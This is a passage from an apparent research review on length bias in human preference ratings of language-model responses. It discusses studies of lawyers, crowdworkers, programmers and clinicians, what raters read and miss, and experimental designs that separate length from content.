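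In a small experiment within the same study, people edited existing summaries to improve them, and other raters compared each edited version with the original without knowing which was which. Raters preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time when it was longer and 76.2% of the time when it was shorter, so they evidently accept a shorter text when it is better. The 12-point difference could be length bias, but adding a missing fact may also improve a summary more than trimming a loose phrase does.

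### Four ways to change the lengths

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it may disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only pairs of similar length | The wording of every response | The mix of prompts and models, and how close the pairs are in quality |
| Shorten the longer response | The shorter response | Useful content, which the cut may remove, and readability |
| Lengthen the shorter response | The longer response | Useful content, which the additions may supply, and the number of errors |
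| Reverse which response is longer | One response and, if the researchers choose, the size of the gap in words | Everything about the rewritten response, including its content and style |

Keeping only pairs of similar length is the simplest design because nobody has to rewrite anything. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) used it in *SyRuP* to test a method for making models follow standing instructions. Twenty people made 400 judgements on 40 pairs of comparable length, and 69.6% of the judgements with a clear choice favoured the new method. Length is unlikely to explain that result, although an automated judge had preselected the pairs. But matched pairs can't show how strongly people favour length, because the responses barely differ in length. To measure that, researchers also need judgements on similar pairs with a length gap.

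Selecting pairs to balance length can introduce other differences. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges, required human-labelled pairs in which the longer response won exactly half the time. Annotators had preferred the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons, so the researchers had to drop many of the pairs in which it won. That left two groups, pairs won by the longer response and pairs won by the shorter one. In an earlier version of the benchmark, annotators were unanimous on 16% of the pairs in one group and 54% in the other. A judge unusually good at close calls would therefore have looked biased towards length. Anyone who keeps only pairs of similar length should also check how closely the annotators agreed.

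Shortening the longer response requires someone to decide what to cut. *EmPO* (2024), a study of empathetic replies, generated new, shorter ones instead of editing. The baseline model's replies averaged 152 characters, compared with 63 for the model under test. Asking the baseline for shorter messages and capping the number of tokens reduced its average to 75. People then rated replies on several aspects of empathy, and only some of these ratings correlated with length. A request for brevity can make a reply less warm, and a cap can cut it off mid-sentence, so the shorter baseline may have been worse in other ways.

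Lengthening the shorter response has the opposite problem, because a model told to write more will usually add some new material. The padded peer reviews at NeurIPS largely avoided this by adding only text that the evaluators already had, so the useful content stayed nearly constant.

Hu and colleagues proposed matching lengths by comparing each test answer with a reference answer in the same length range. In their example of the possibly offensive tweet, people and GPT-4 agreed once both answers were long. One prompt is not enough to show that this happens generally.

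### Pairs that people have already judged equal

Researchers can also take two texts of different lengths that people consider equally good and see which one a judge prefers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, did this with translations. A language model rephrased existing translations between English and ten other languages, and an automated check selected 1,851 pairs of similar quality. Two professional bilingual annotators for each language then assessed both versions without being told which was shorter. The researchers kept the 1,759 pairs that both annotators judged equal.

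The study used these pairs to test automated measures of translation quality. Some tended to favor the shorter translation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only about 41% of the time. Researchers could easily show the same pairs to new human raters and require them to choose. If the raters picked the longer version 60% of the time, that would be fairly direct evidence of length bias.

A result near 50% would be harder to interpret. Like the professional essay raters, the annotators who approved the pairs may have given some credit for length. New raters with the same bias would then choose each version about half the time, and their bias would go unnoticed. Many raters might also not notice which version was longer, because about 60% of the pairs differed by 20 tokens or less in passages of a few hundred tokens.

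### Reversing the lengths of legal documents

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It covers 30 tasks typical of large US law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour or drafting questions for an interview with a defendant. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions at each of three quality levels, so that no single unusually good or bad document could decide the result. The prompt asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on all six dimensions of quality: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take positions, and handling of ambiguity.

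The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Together, the lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and chose the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

In 99.3% of those comparisons, the higher-level document was also the longer one. Excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones and 1.4 times as long as good ones. The lawyers therefore chose the longer document about two-thirds of the time, and we can't tell from their labels whether they were responding to quality or length.

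The most experienced lawyers were the least likely to choose the higher-level document, which was nearly always the longer one. Those with at least 20 years in practice chose it 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Senior lawyers may be less impressed by length, may value brevity more, or may have been less sensitive to the differences that the prompts created. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could also be due to chance. The result differs from the essay-grading studies in which experienced raters' scores were slightly more closely related to length.

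To separate length from quality level, Yang and colleagues asked some of the lawyers to return. They kept each excellent document as it was and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, with this target length:

target = 2 × (length of excellent document) − (length of weaker document)

If the excellent document had 1,400 words and the intermediate one had 700, the target for the new intermediate document was 2,100, which kept the 700-word gap but made the intermediate document the longer one. The prompt still asked for intermediate quality and added only the requested length. The researchers accepted the first complete document that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent one. If a document missed the target, they adjusted the requested length and tried again.

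Twelve lawyers made 300 new judgements, with the two documents in random order. Each replaced an earlier judgement by the same lawyer about the same excellent document, so differences between lawyers or tasks can't explain the change.

| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent document won before | Excellent document won after | Drop in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
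| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

If the lawyers had judged only features that the rewriting didn't change, the win rate would have stayed near 70%. If they had always chosen the longer document, it would have fallen from nearly 100% to zero. The result lies between these extremes. Only 12 lawyers took part, so the intervals are wide, but they all exclude zero.

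### Splitting the preference into two parts

Yang and colleagues estimate how much of the preference went with length by assuming that two things move the win rate away from 50%. Q is the advantage that the excellent document has for reasons other than length, and L is the advantage that a document gets from being the longer one. Before the reversal, both favour the excellent document. Afterwards, L counts against it:

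0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 0.266, so L is 13.3 percentage points and Q is 7.0. The excellent document's original win rate was 20.3 points above 50%, and L makes up about 66% of that margin. Under the model, the excellent document would have won 57% of the time if neither document had been longer.

The 95% interval for L runs from 5.7 to 20.5 points, and the interval for Q from 0.7 to 13.2. The share that goes with length could be anywhere from 44% to 94%. These intervals reflect differences between the 12 lawyers, but they don't account for similarities between judgements on the same task, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

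The model adds and subtracts percentage points, whereas the Bradley-Terry model uses scores. That choice hardly matters here. If we convert the two win rates to Bradley-Terry scores and repeat the calculation, length accounts for about 65% of the advantage.

The size of the gap may matter more. In the example above, reversing the 700-word gap made it proportionally smaller. The excellent document was originally twice as long as its rival, but the rewritten rival was only 1.5 times as long as the excellent document. If lawyers respond to proportions, length helped the excellent document more before the reversal than it hurt that document afterwards. Arena's measure, which divides the gap by the combined length, falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If the effect of length shrank in the same ratio, length would have contributed about 16.7 points to the original advantage, or 82% of it.

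Length mattered much less in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with edited summaries. The win rates were 88.6% for longer edits and 76.2% for shorter ones, so the same equations give an L of 6.2 points and a Q of 32.4. If the longer and shorter edits were equally large improvements, length would account for only 16% of the longer edits' advantage. This may be partly because a person had deliberately improved each summary, whereas the three levels of legal writing were hard to tell apart. Yang and colleagues chose a subtle difference so that the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. Raters who can't easily see which text is better may rely more on length.

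### If the longer rewrite was also better

The equations assume that rewriting the weaker document changed its length and nothing else that lawyers care about. In the example, the rewrite is 1,400 words longer than the original. The assumption holds only if those words add no useful analysis, or if new faults cancel out any useful analysis they add.

Let u be the number of percentage points that the rewrite gained from better content. The second equation becomes

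0.5 + Q − L − u = 0.437

and L is now half of what remains after subtracting u from the 26.7-point drop.

| Gain from the rewrite's content (u) | Effect of length (L) | Other advantages (Q) | Share of the original advantage due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 18.3 | 2.0 | 90% |
| 0 points | 13.3 | 7.0 | 66% |
| 10 points | 8.3 | 12.0 | 41% |
| 20 points | 3.3 | 17.0 | 16% |
| 26.7 points | 0 | 20.3 | 0% |

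*Calculated from the overall win rates in Yang and colleagues' experiment*

In the last row, the lawyers have no length bias. They first preferred the excellent document because it had more valuable content, and then preferred the rewrite because it had even more. In the first row, the rewriting made the document worse, perhaps because the model had to fill 2,100 words while aiming for only intermediate depth and completeness. The lawyers would then have had to favour length even more strongly to choose the rewrite as often as they did.

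Another part of the study suggests which row is closest. On other tasks, the lawyers scored documents against checklists that legal experts had written. When the researchers compared excellent and intermediate documents on individual checklist items, the excellent document earned more points 14.1% of the time, fewer points 10.5% of the time, and the same number 75.4% of the time. The excellent documents were twice as long but met very few additional requirements. If documents written to be excellent gained so little, a longer intermediate document may not have gained much either, which would suggest that u is small.

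However, the checklists may have missed what the longer documents did better. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise qualities that are hard to list in advance, such as persuasive force, and point out that quality in law often lies in edge cases and nuance, which take space. They therefore decline to call the 66% a measure of length bias. Scoring the rewritten documents against the same checklists, with the word counts hidden, would give at least a rough estimate of u.

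### Why larger gaps did not bring more wins

Yang and colleagues also divided the original 1,530 comparisons into four groups by how much the responses differed in length, which gave further evidence about how length might have affected people's judgments.

| Length gap in words | How often the higher-level document won |
|---|---|
| 3 to 337 | 64.0% |
| 337 to 595 | 67.1% |
| 596 to 961 | 70.7% |
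| 962 to 3,171 | 65.7% |

The win rate rose over the first three groups and then fell, much as it did for the answers in Indian languages, although the gaps here were far larger. A statistical test showed no clear relation between gap size and choice (p = 0.206), so the rise and fall may be noise.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was. That would make sense if the lawyers used length as a quick tiebreaker, and they typically spent only about two minutes on a comparison. It would also make the change in proportions after the reversal less of a problem.

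But content doesn't easily explain the result either. The largest gaps should mostly come from comparisons between excellent and intermediate documents, where the difference in quality was meant to be greatest. If extra length brought extra value, the higher-level document should have won most easily there. Perhaps the longest documents contained enough repetition to cancel out their better analysis, or perhaps lawyers found it hard to compare two documents when one ran to thousands of words. The groups also contain different tasks, and some tasks may call for shorter documents.

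### What unchanged pairs would add

People sometimes change their minds about which of two responses is better, even when neither response has changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their judgements were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one response only "slightly better" that the researchers excluded those pairs when testing models.

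Inconsistency alone wouldn't lower the average win rate in the lawyers' experiment, because a lawyer who wavers between two documents is equally likely to waver in either direction. A general change between the two rounds could lower it, for example if the lawyers were more hurried when they returned, or more tired because the rewritten pairs took longer to read. If they paid less attention, their choices would have become more random, which would have moved the win rate towards 50% but shouldn't have moved it any lower. Inattention could therefore explain at most 20.3 points of the 26.7-point drop, unless the drop below 50% was due to chance.

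Including some of the original pairs in the second round would settle this. If the excellent document still won about 70% of the unchanged pairs, the drop in the others must have come from the rewriting. Other pairs could include weaker documents that the model had rewritten at their original length, to show whether rewriting alone affects people's choices.

### An experiment that could separate length from content

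To measure length bias, researchers need to vary length and useful content independently. They could prepare four versions of each response. Two would contain only the basic content, one in 400 words and one in 800. The other two would add several useful points, also in 400 and 800 words. Each rater would compare two versions chosen at random.

| Comparison | What differs | What it would mean if raters preferred the first version |
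|---|---|---|
| Basic content in 800 words against basic content in 400 | Length | They have a length bias |
| Added points in 800 words against basic content in 800 | Useful content | They notice and value the added points |
| Added points in 400 words against basic content in 800 | Both, in opposite directions | The added points matter more to them than length |

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the weaker document gained words and possibly content too. Here, the first comparison measures the effect of words alone. The second shows whether raters can recognise better content without length as a cue, and the third shows whether they favour length or content when the two conflict. A rater could show both a length bias and a strong preference for useful content.

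The hardest part would be making sure that the two basic versions are equally useful. If a reviewer compares the full texts, the reviewer's own attitude to length may affect the verdict, as it may have done with the translations. A safer method would be to extract every claim from each version and have experts assess the claims as a list, without seeing the text. Researchers could also give each version to different readers and test what they can do with it. For a legal memo, they could test whether a lawyer who has read only that version can correctly advise the client. If readers of the 400-word and 800-word versions do equally well, the extra 400 words were probably verbosity.

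Fitting the added points into 400 words may make the text harder to follow, so a rater who prefers the 800-word version may be valuing its clarity. Examples and clear transitions can help the reader even when they add no new claims. The tests of what readers can do would detect much of this loss of clarity, because readers should make more mistakes or take longer when a text is too dense.

Such a study would also need more raters than the 12 lawyers who returned. Additional judgements from the same people would do little to show whether others share their tastes. Other things being equal, four times as many lawyers would roughly halve the width of the intervals, from about 15 points to about 7 for L.

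## Do raters read long responses to the end, and do they miss errors?

Raters often skip the last part of a response, and people who check a language model's answers miss many errors even after reading carefully. Whether they miss more errors in longer responses is less certain, because the evidence on unread text and the evidence on missed errors come from different people doing different tasks.

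### Recording what raters read

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied raters' reading online, without the laboratory equipment that eye tracking usually requires. Participants saw a prompt and two responses as blurred text on a web page and moved the mouse over the words to reveal them. Earlier experiments had found that this method captures skipping and re-reading much as eye tracking does. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, contains preference labels and a record of how each rater read.

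The 300 participants were native English speakers from Prolific. Each saw ten pairs of responses and chose the more helpful response in each pair. The 1,000 pairs came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and three people judged each pair. Participants were instructed to read both responses carefully, but everyone received the same $3, so those who read less could finish sooner and earn more per hour.

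| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word coverage | Share of words on which the mouse rested for at least 160 milliseconds | 55% of the words in responses, 59% in prompts |
| Re-reading | Leaving the prompt or a response and later returning to it | 54% of trials |
| Looping | Going back and forth between the two responses | About 18% of raters |
| Path length | Number of moves between the prompt and the responses before choosing | 2.47 on average |
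| Reading time | Milliseconds per word, over both responses | 315 for raters who agreed with each other, 338 for those who disagreed |

*Measures and results from de Langis and colleagues*

Readers barely pause on words such as "a" and "the", so a coverage of 55% doesn't mean that participants ignored nearly half of each response. In some trials, though, participants apparently chose without spending even a second on the prompt or on one of the responses. Visiting the prompt and both responses takes at least two moves, and returning to one of them takes at least one more. If everyone had visited all three sections and 54% had re-read something, the average path would have had at least 2.54 moves, but it had 2.47.

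### Where participants stopped

Participants rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.71 words in the responses they rejected and 15.63 in those they chose. De Langis and colleagues don't explain how they counted these words. The count must exclude some of the words the mouse missed, since 55% coverage would leave about 60 words of an average response uncovered.

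They suggest that people often recognise the worse response early and see no need to finish it. In that case, participants skip text because they have already chosen, which does little harm. But a participant may also reject a response because they stopped reading before its most useful part. The mouse record doesn't show when a participant decided, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

Participants re-read the response they went on to choose more often than anything else, in 38.4% of trials, compared with 25.4% for the response they rejected. Among those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, as if to confirm the decision. During that last look they could still notice a fault in the chosen response, but not a useful point near the end of the other one.

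A rater can read a flawed passage and still choose the response that contains it. In one pair, the prompt asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, in 16 words. The other, at about 60 words, mentions mayonnaise and mustard, claims that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, and offers more recipes. One participant's mouse lingered on the words about the weapon, but the participant chose that response.

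No response in PreferRead has more than 338 words, after De Langis and colleagues excluded the longest tenth of items to spare participants. The ordinary GPT-4 answers in Hu and colleagues' study averaged 364 words. Participants who skip the end of a 140-word response probably skip more of an 800-word one, but the PreferRead data can't show how much more.

The method may also have changed how people read. Some participants in a pilot study complained that the mouse slowed them down, which could lead people to skip more than usual. Others said seeing only a few words at a time helped them concentrate. The researchers also dropped the 1.9% of trials in which participants had read less than a tenth of the words. Some of these participants may have clicked ahead by accident, but others may have been the study's hastiest raters.

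### Whether skipping goes with disagreement

The three raters of each pair often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was only 0.25. This is not unusual for a subjective task. De Langis and colleagues reported 59% raw agreement, close to the 63% that the creators of HH-RLHF reported for their annotators.

Disagreement was associated with slower reading, longer paths and looping between the responses. The most likely reason is that people hesitate when the responses are close in quality, so slow reading may result from a hard choice rather than cause bad labels. Re-reading was more common among participants who agreed, so it may help if raters don't keep going back and forth between the responses.

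Word coverage had no clear relation to agreement. Participants who agreed had covered 58% of the words on average, and those who disagreed had covered 57%. The researchers take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm label quality.

However, raters can agree and still be wrong. If all three skip the last 40 words of a response and miss a false claim there, they can unanimously choose that response. The skipped words in PreferRead clustered near the ends of responses, so raters probably missed some of the same text. A majority vote corrects only mistakes that one rater makes alone. To find out whether skimming harmed the labels, the researchers would have needed to know which response in each pair was really better.

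### How much the lawyers could have read

The time raters spend on longer texts puts a rough limit on how much they can have read. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 1.92 minutes for each comparison. Participants in PreferRead took 315 to 338 milliseconds per word, or 178 to 190 words a minute. At that pace, a rater could read about 340 to 365 words in 1.92 minutes.

The lawyers didn't have to uncover words with a mouse, so they could probably read faster. If we assume they read 240 words a minute, they could read about 460 words per comparison. But the longer document in a pair typically had about 595 more words than the shorter one, so a lawyer reading at that speed couldn't have finished even the extra text.

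This calculation is too strict in one respect. Each lawyer saw three documents for a task, one at each quality level, and compared every pair. Each document therefore appeared in two comparisons, and a lawyer who remembered it didn't need to reread it. We should compare the total time for the three comparisons with the total length of the three documents.

Documents of 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 words would fit both the typical length ratios in the study and its median length gap. They total 4,400 words.

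| Reading speed | Words in one comparison (1.92 minutes) | Words in three comparisons (5.76 minutes) | Share of 4,400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 words a minute | 365 | 1,100 | 25% |
| 240 words a minute | 460 | 1,380 | 31% |
| 400 words a minute | 770 | 2,300 | 52% |

*Calculated from the median time in Yang and colleagues' study, with assumed document lengths. The first speed is the faster of the two in PreferRead, and the others are assumptions.*

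Multiplying the median by three may underestimate the time per task, since the first comparison probably took much longer than the other two. The study's total of 242 hours gives a more generous limit, an average of 4.8 minutes per judgement. That average includes the checklist scoring, which took longer than the comparisons. Even if each comparison had taken 4.8 minutes, a lawyer reading 240 words a minute would have read only about 3,500 of the 4,400 words over three comparisons.

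The lawyers were not short of time, since the study encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgement and they typically used about a tenth of that. They may have felt that they didn't need to read everything. The documents also made it easy to skip parts, because the prompt that produced them asked for numbered sections with descriptive headings and a closing element such as a summary table or a list of key takeaways. A lawyer could therefore learn the main conclusions from the end without reading the middle, and could easily miss a mistake there. PreferRead's participants, by contrast, mostly skipped the end.

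Some evidence also counts against hurried reading as the cause of the lawyers' preference for longer documents. Yang and colleagues split the judgements by how long each one took, and lawyers chose the higher-level document 64.9% of the time in the faster half and 70.8% in the slower half. That document was nearly always the longer one, so lawyers chose the longer document more often when they took more time. They may have noticed more of its merits. But longer documents also take longer to read, so the two halves may contain different kinds of pairs.

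### Errors that programmers overlooked

Raters can also miss an error in a passage they have read. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Two of them checked the answers sentence by sentence and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary text in 77%.

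Some answers were both wordy and wrong because ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. When asked how Java's public, private and protected access settings differ, it wrote at length about general ideas such as encapsulation and inheritance but didn't explain the differences. The researchers saw irrelevant text more often in answers with this kind of misunderstanding, so in these cases a reader could have taken the extra text as a warning.

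Twelve programmers, eleven of them students and one a professional engineer, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They worked from a set of eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Each participant had 20 minutes and could run code, search the web and read documentation, but couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. On average they finished about five questions, at four minutes each. That was twice as long as the lawyers spent on each pair, even though these answers were much shorter.

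The twelve participants in Kabir and colleagues' study failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Skimming is unlikely to be the main reason, because ten of them said they had read through the answers looking for flaws in the reasoning, and all twelve had tested code from at least one answer. The study found that participants often missed errors that were hard to check, such as those that required running a program or searching through long documentation.

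When the researchers asked participants why they had missed the errors, seven said that the explanations were logical, comprehensive and easy to read. Six mentioned their lack of expertise, but participants' familiarity with a topic was not significantly related to whether they overlooked a wrong answer about it. Extra length can make an answer look comprehensive, so these comments fit the idea that people assume a full answer is a good one.

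Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the comparisons. Hosking and colleagues, who wrote before the final version of the study appeared, gave this figure as 39%. Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. But ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so about 63% would have been wrong even if participants had chosen without regard to correctness. With only 56 pairs of ratings, the difference could be due to chance.

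The study doesn't show whether participants missed more errors in longer answers. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens and the human answers 214, but the human answers varied so much in length that many must have been longer than ChatGPT's. Participants rated the human answers as more concise and more correct, and preferred them in 65% of comparisons, so wordy answers evidently didn't impress them in general. The study also tested GPT-3.5, and current models are far stronger, so their errors may be rarer and harder to spot.

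### What clinicians noticed and what they preferred

In a much larger study, *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 730 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians compared answers to clinical questions without knowing which of 13 language models had written them. They also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe answers.

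The answers raters preferred were longer on average, and Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor guide to safety. GPT-OSS 120B ranked first by preference but received negative scores for harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second. However, some models faced harder questions than others, so comparisons between them are unreliable.

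Individual choices give a more favourable picture of the clinicians' judgement.

| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Both scored the same | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

*Calculated from the rates in Elhassan and colleagues, for about 5,160 comparisons*

In the study, the preferred answer was no more accurate than the other in 39% of comparisons, and no safer in 46%. Most of these were ties, so the clinician had to choose on other grounds. When clinicians gave the two answers different scores for accuracy, they preferred the one they had scored higher about 97% of the time. For harmlessness, the figure was 93%.

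These figures can't show which errors clinicians overlooked, because the same person chose the answer and scored it. Suppose the longer answer recommends ten times the correct dose and the clinician doesn't notice. The clinician will score that answer as accurate and safe, and may well prefer it. If so, the scores and the preference will agree even though both are wrong.

Clinicians found faults in long answers as well as short ones. They gave negative accuracy scores to about 24% of short answers and 50% of long ones. Some of this difference probably reflects harder questions, since accuracy failures also rose from 24% to 39% when the case description was longer. Even so, clinicians would be unlikely to find so many faults in long answers if they had stopped checking them altogether. They may have missed others, but measuring how many would require a second, more thorough check.

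Elhassan and colleagues compared whole models and found that, among short answers, the models clinicians preferred also tended to score higher for accuracy, with a correlation of 0.62. Among long answers, the correlation was 0.01. We would expect this if long answers made it harder to see which model was more accurate. But the evidence is weak because the correlations are based on at most 13 models, which had answered different questions.

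The researchers also estimate that surface features explain slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness do. They count length and the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness as surface features. Calling completeness superficial is misleading, because a complete answer may be more useful to a clinician. The estimate also doesn't show how much length contributed by itself.

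### When skimming changes a label

Skipping part of a response doesn't change the label if the rater would have made the same choice after reading everything, which is probably common. For example, if one response misunderstands the question in its first line and the other answers it correctly, the remaining text will seldom change the rater's choice.

Partial reading is riskier in the roast chicken example, where all the answers share an opening sentence. A rater who reads only that sentence can tell only that one answer is longer. If they choose it for its length, the label will be right if the unread text is a useful caveat and wrong if it is a false claim. Skipping text can also count against a longer response, because raters give no credit for useful points they didn't read.

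Unread errors may favour long responses. Suppose that responses contain one error for every 400 words, and that a rater reads only the first 400 words of each. If the rater recognises 60% of the errors they read, which is about the rate at which Kabir and colleagues' participants recognised wrong answers, they will notice an average of 0.6 errors in both a 400-word response and an 800-word response, although the longer one contains twice as many.

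| Length of the response | Errors it contains | Errors the rater reads | Errors the rater recognises, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 800 words | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1,600 words | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |

The longest response has four times as many errors as the shortest, but a rater who stops at 400 words recognises the same number in both. Someone who read all 1,600 words would recognise 2.4 errors on average and have good reason to prefer the short response. The rater who stops early lacks that reason, so even a slight preference for length could decide the choice.

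Noticing the additional errors would probably change some labels, since clinicians almost always chose the answer they considered more accurate. Missed errors may also have affected the lawyers who preferred the weaker document once it was the longer one, but Yang and colleagues didn't test which errors the lawyers had noticed.

### Missed errors as a function of length

| Raters | Unread text | Missed errors | Response length |
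|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers in PreferRead | Recorded with the mouse | Not measured | Up to 338 words |
| Lawyers | Only inferred from the time they took | Not measured | Recorded, and reversed in some pairs |
| Programmers | Only described in interviews | 39% of wrong answers overlooked | Recorded, but not compared with the errors they missed |
| Clinicians | Not measured | Hidden, because the same person chose and scored | Recorded, and compared with the errors they noticed |

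None of these four studies measures how the share of missed errors changes with length. PreferRead and the lawyers' times suggest that raters leave more unread as responses grow, and the programmers' results show that people miss errors even in fairly short answers. Hosking and colleagues compared participants' error marks with their own checks across different tones of writing, but not across different lengths.

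In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, participants recognised wrong answers about as well with long explanations as with bare statements of confidence, so additional text doesn't seem to hide errors by itself. But most people could easily finish GPT-3.5's long explanations, so the experiment can't show what happens when the error is in a part of the response that raters don't reach. Researchers could test this by placing the same false sentence near the start of an 800-word response for some raters and near the end for others, then comparing how often each group chooses that response.

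## Do raters agree less when responses are longer?

Raters may agree less when responses are longer, but nobody seems to have measured this adequately for people comparing two model responses. Existing evidence suggests that agreement depends heavily on how close the responses are in quality, but there is much less evidence about length. Even a good measurement would need careful interpretation, because raters who pick the longer response without reading will agree with each other, sometimes more often than careful raters do.

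### Total length, length gap and difficulty

Total length is the number of words a rater has to read across both responses. Two 800-word responses have the same total length as one of 200 words and one of 1,400, but the length gap is zero in the first pair and 1,200 words in the second.

Raters could agree less when the two responses are longer in total, because they skip different passages or have more points to weigh differently. They could also agree more, since a long response has more room for a fault so obvious that everyone rejects it. A large difference in length between the two responses can also raise or lower agreement. It makes the choice easy if nearly all raters like detail, but divides them if half want a full explanation and half want a quick answer.

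Difficult prompts often lead to long responses, and raters may disagree about the responses for reasons unrelated to length, such as not knowing the subject. Agreement also varies by kind of task. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark with four human judgements for each pair, it averaged 67.0% but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. If the tasks with the least agreement also call for the longest answers, length will seem to cause disagreement in the combined data even if it has no effect.

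A fair test would compare short and long pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the same difference in quality within each pair, and would vary total length and length gap separately. It would also keep the raters, instructions and treatment of ties the same. Adding prompt length to a regression may not be enough, because the effect of response length may depend on the prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that response length counted for more in people's ratings when the prompt was long or the topic controversial.

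### Disagreement about how much detail to give

*Diverging Preferences* looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counted a pair of responses as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Agreement measured by weighted kappa, where 0 means chance level, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

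The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per pair. The most common was verbosity, which contributed to 38% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. This category covers any disagreement about the right amount of detail, explanation or examples, so it includes thoroughness as well as useless words. In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the other explains in 53 words that it depends on the person. Someone who has to buy a present this afternoon could reasonably choose differently from someone who is just curious.

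Errors played a part in only 14% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2, so the researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. But they inferred the causes from the text, and they agreed moderately with one another on the full set of causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Someone who sees a 356-word response next to a 53-word one is likely to name length as the cause, even if the rater objected to something else.

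The percentages also can't show that a length gap lowers agreement, because the samples contained only pairs on which raters disagreed. A gap of 300 words may be just as common among pairs on which everyone agreed.

### The same pairs judged in two formats

If length makes some pairs of responses hard to judge, raters should disagree on those pairs however the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, didn't examine length, but they tested whether raters disagree on the same pairs in two rating formats. They had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's data. Two people judged each pair in both formats, once by rating each response separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better response and indicating how much better it was.

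Overall agreement was similar whether raters scored responses separately (weighted kappa of 0.48) or compared them directly (0.43). But raters mostly disagreed on different pairs in the two formats. Between formats, the correlation in the amount of disagreement was only 0.2, and the overlap in the most disputed pairs was 0.25. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the particular pair.

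That conclusion may be too strong. With only two annotators, chance strongly affects whether a pair looks disputed, which lowers the correlation even if some pairs are consistently harder. About 10% of pairs were highly disputed in one format and 13% in the other. If those disputes were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 0.11, but it was more than twice that.

Still, the result is a reason for caution in any study of length. Raters can see the length gap when they compare two responses directly, but may not notice it when they score them separately. The relation between length and agreement could therefore differ between the two formats, even with the same responses and raters.

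### When the responses are close in quality

Some of the longest responses that people compare come from systems that search the scientific literature and write a report. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank reports from six such systems, three reports at a time, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each set, which yielded 600 pairwise comparisons, and the two agreed on 55.0% of them.

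| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% |
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |

*Results from Hwang and colleagues*

Agreement was about 18 points higher when the experts compared the best system with the worst than when they compared the best two. The systems may also have written reports of different lengths, which could have made some choices easier. Hurried reading is unlikely to explain the low overall agreement, since experts took 45 to 50 minutes for each set of three reports. But they weighed qualities differently. One expert's rankings most closely matched their own ratings of relevance and completeness, while another put much more weight on citations.

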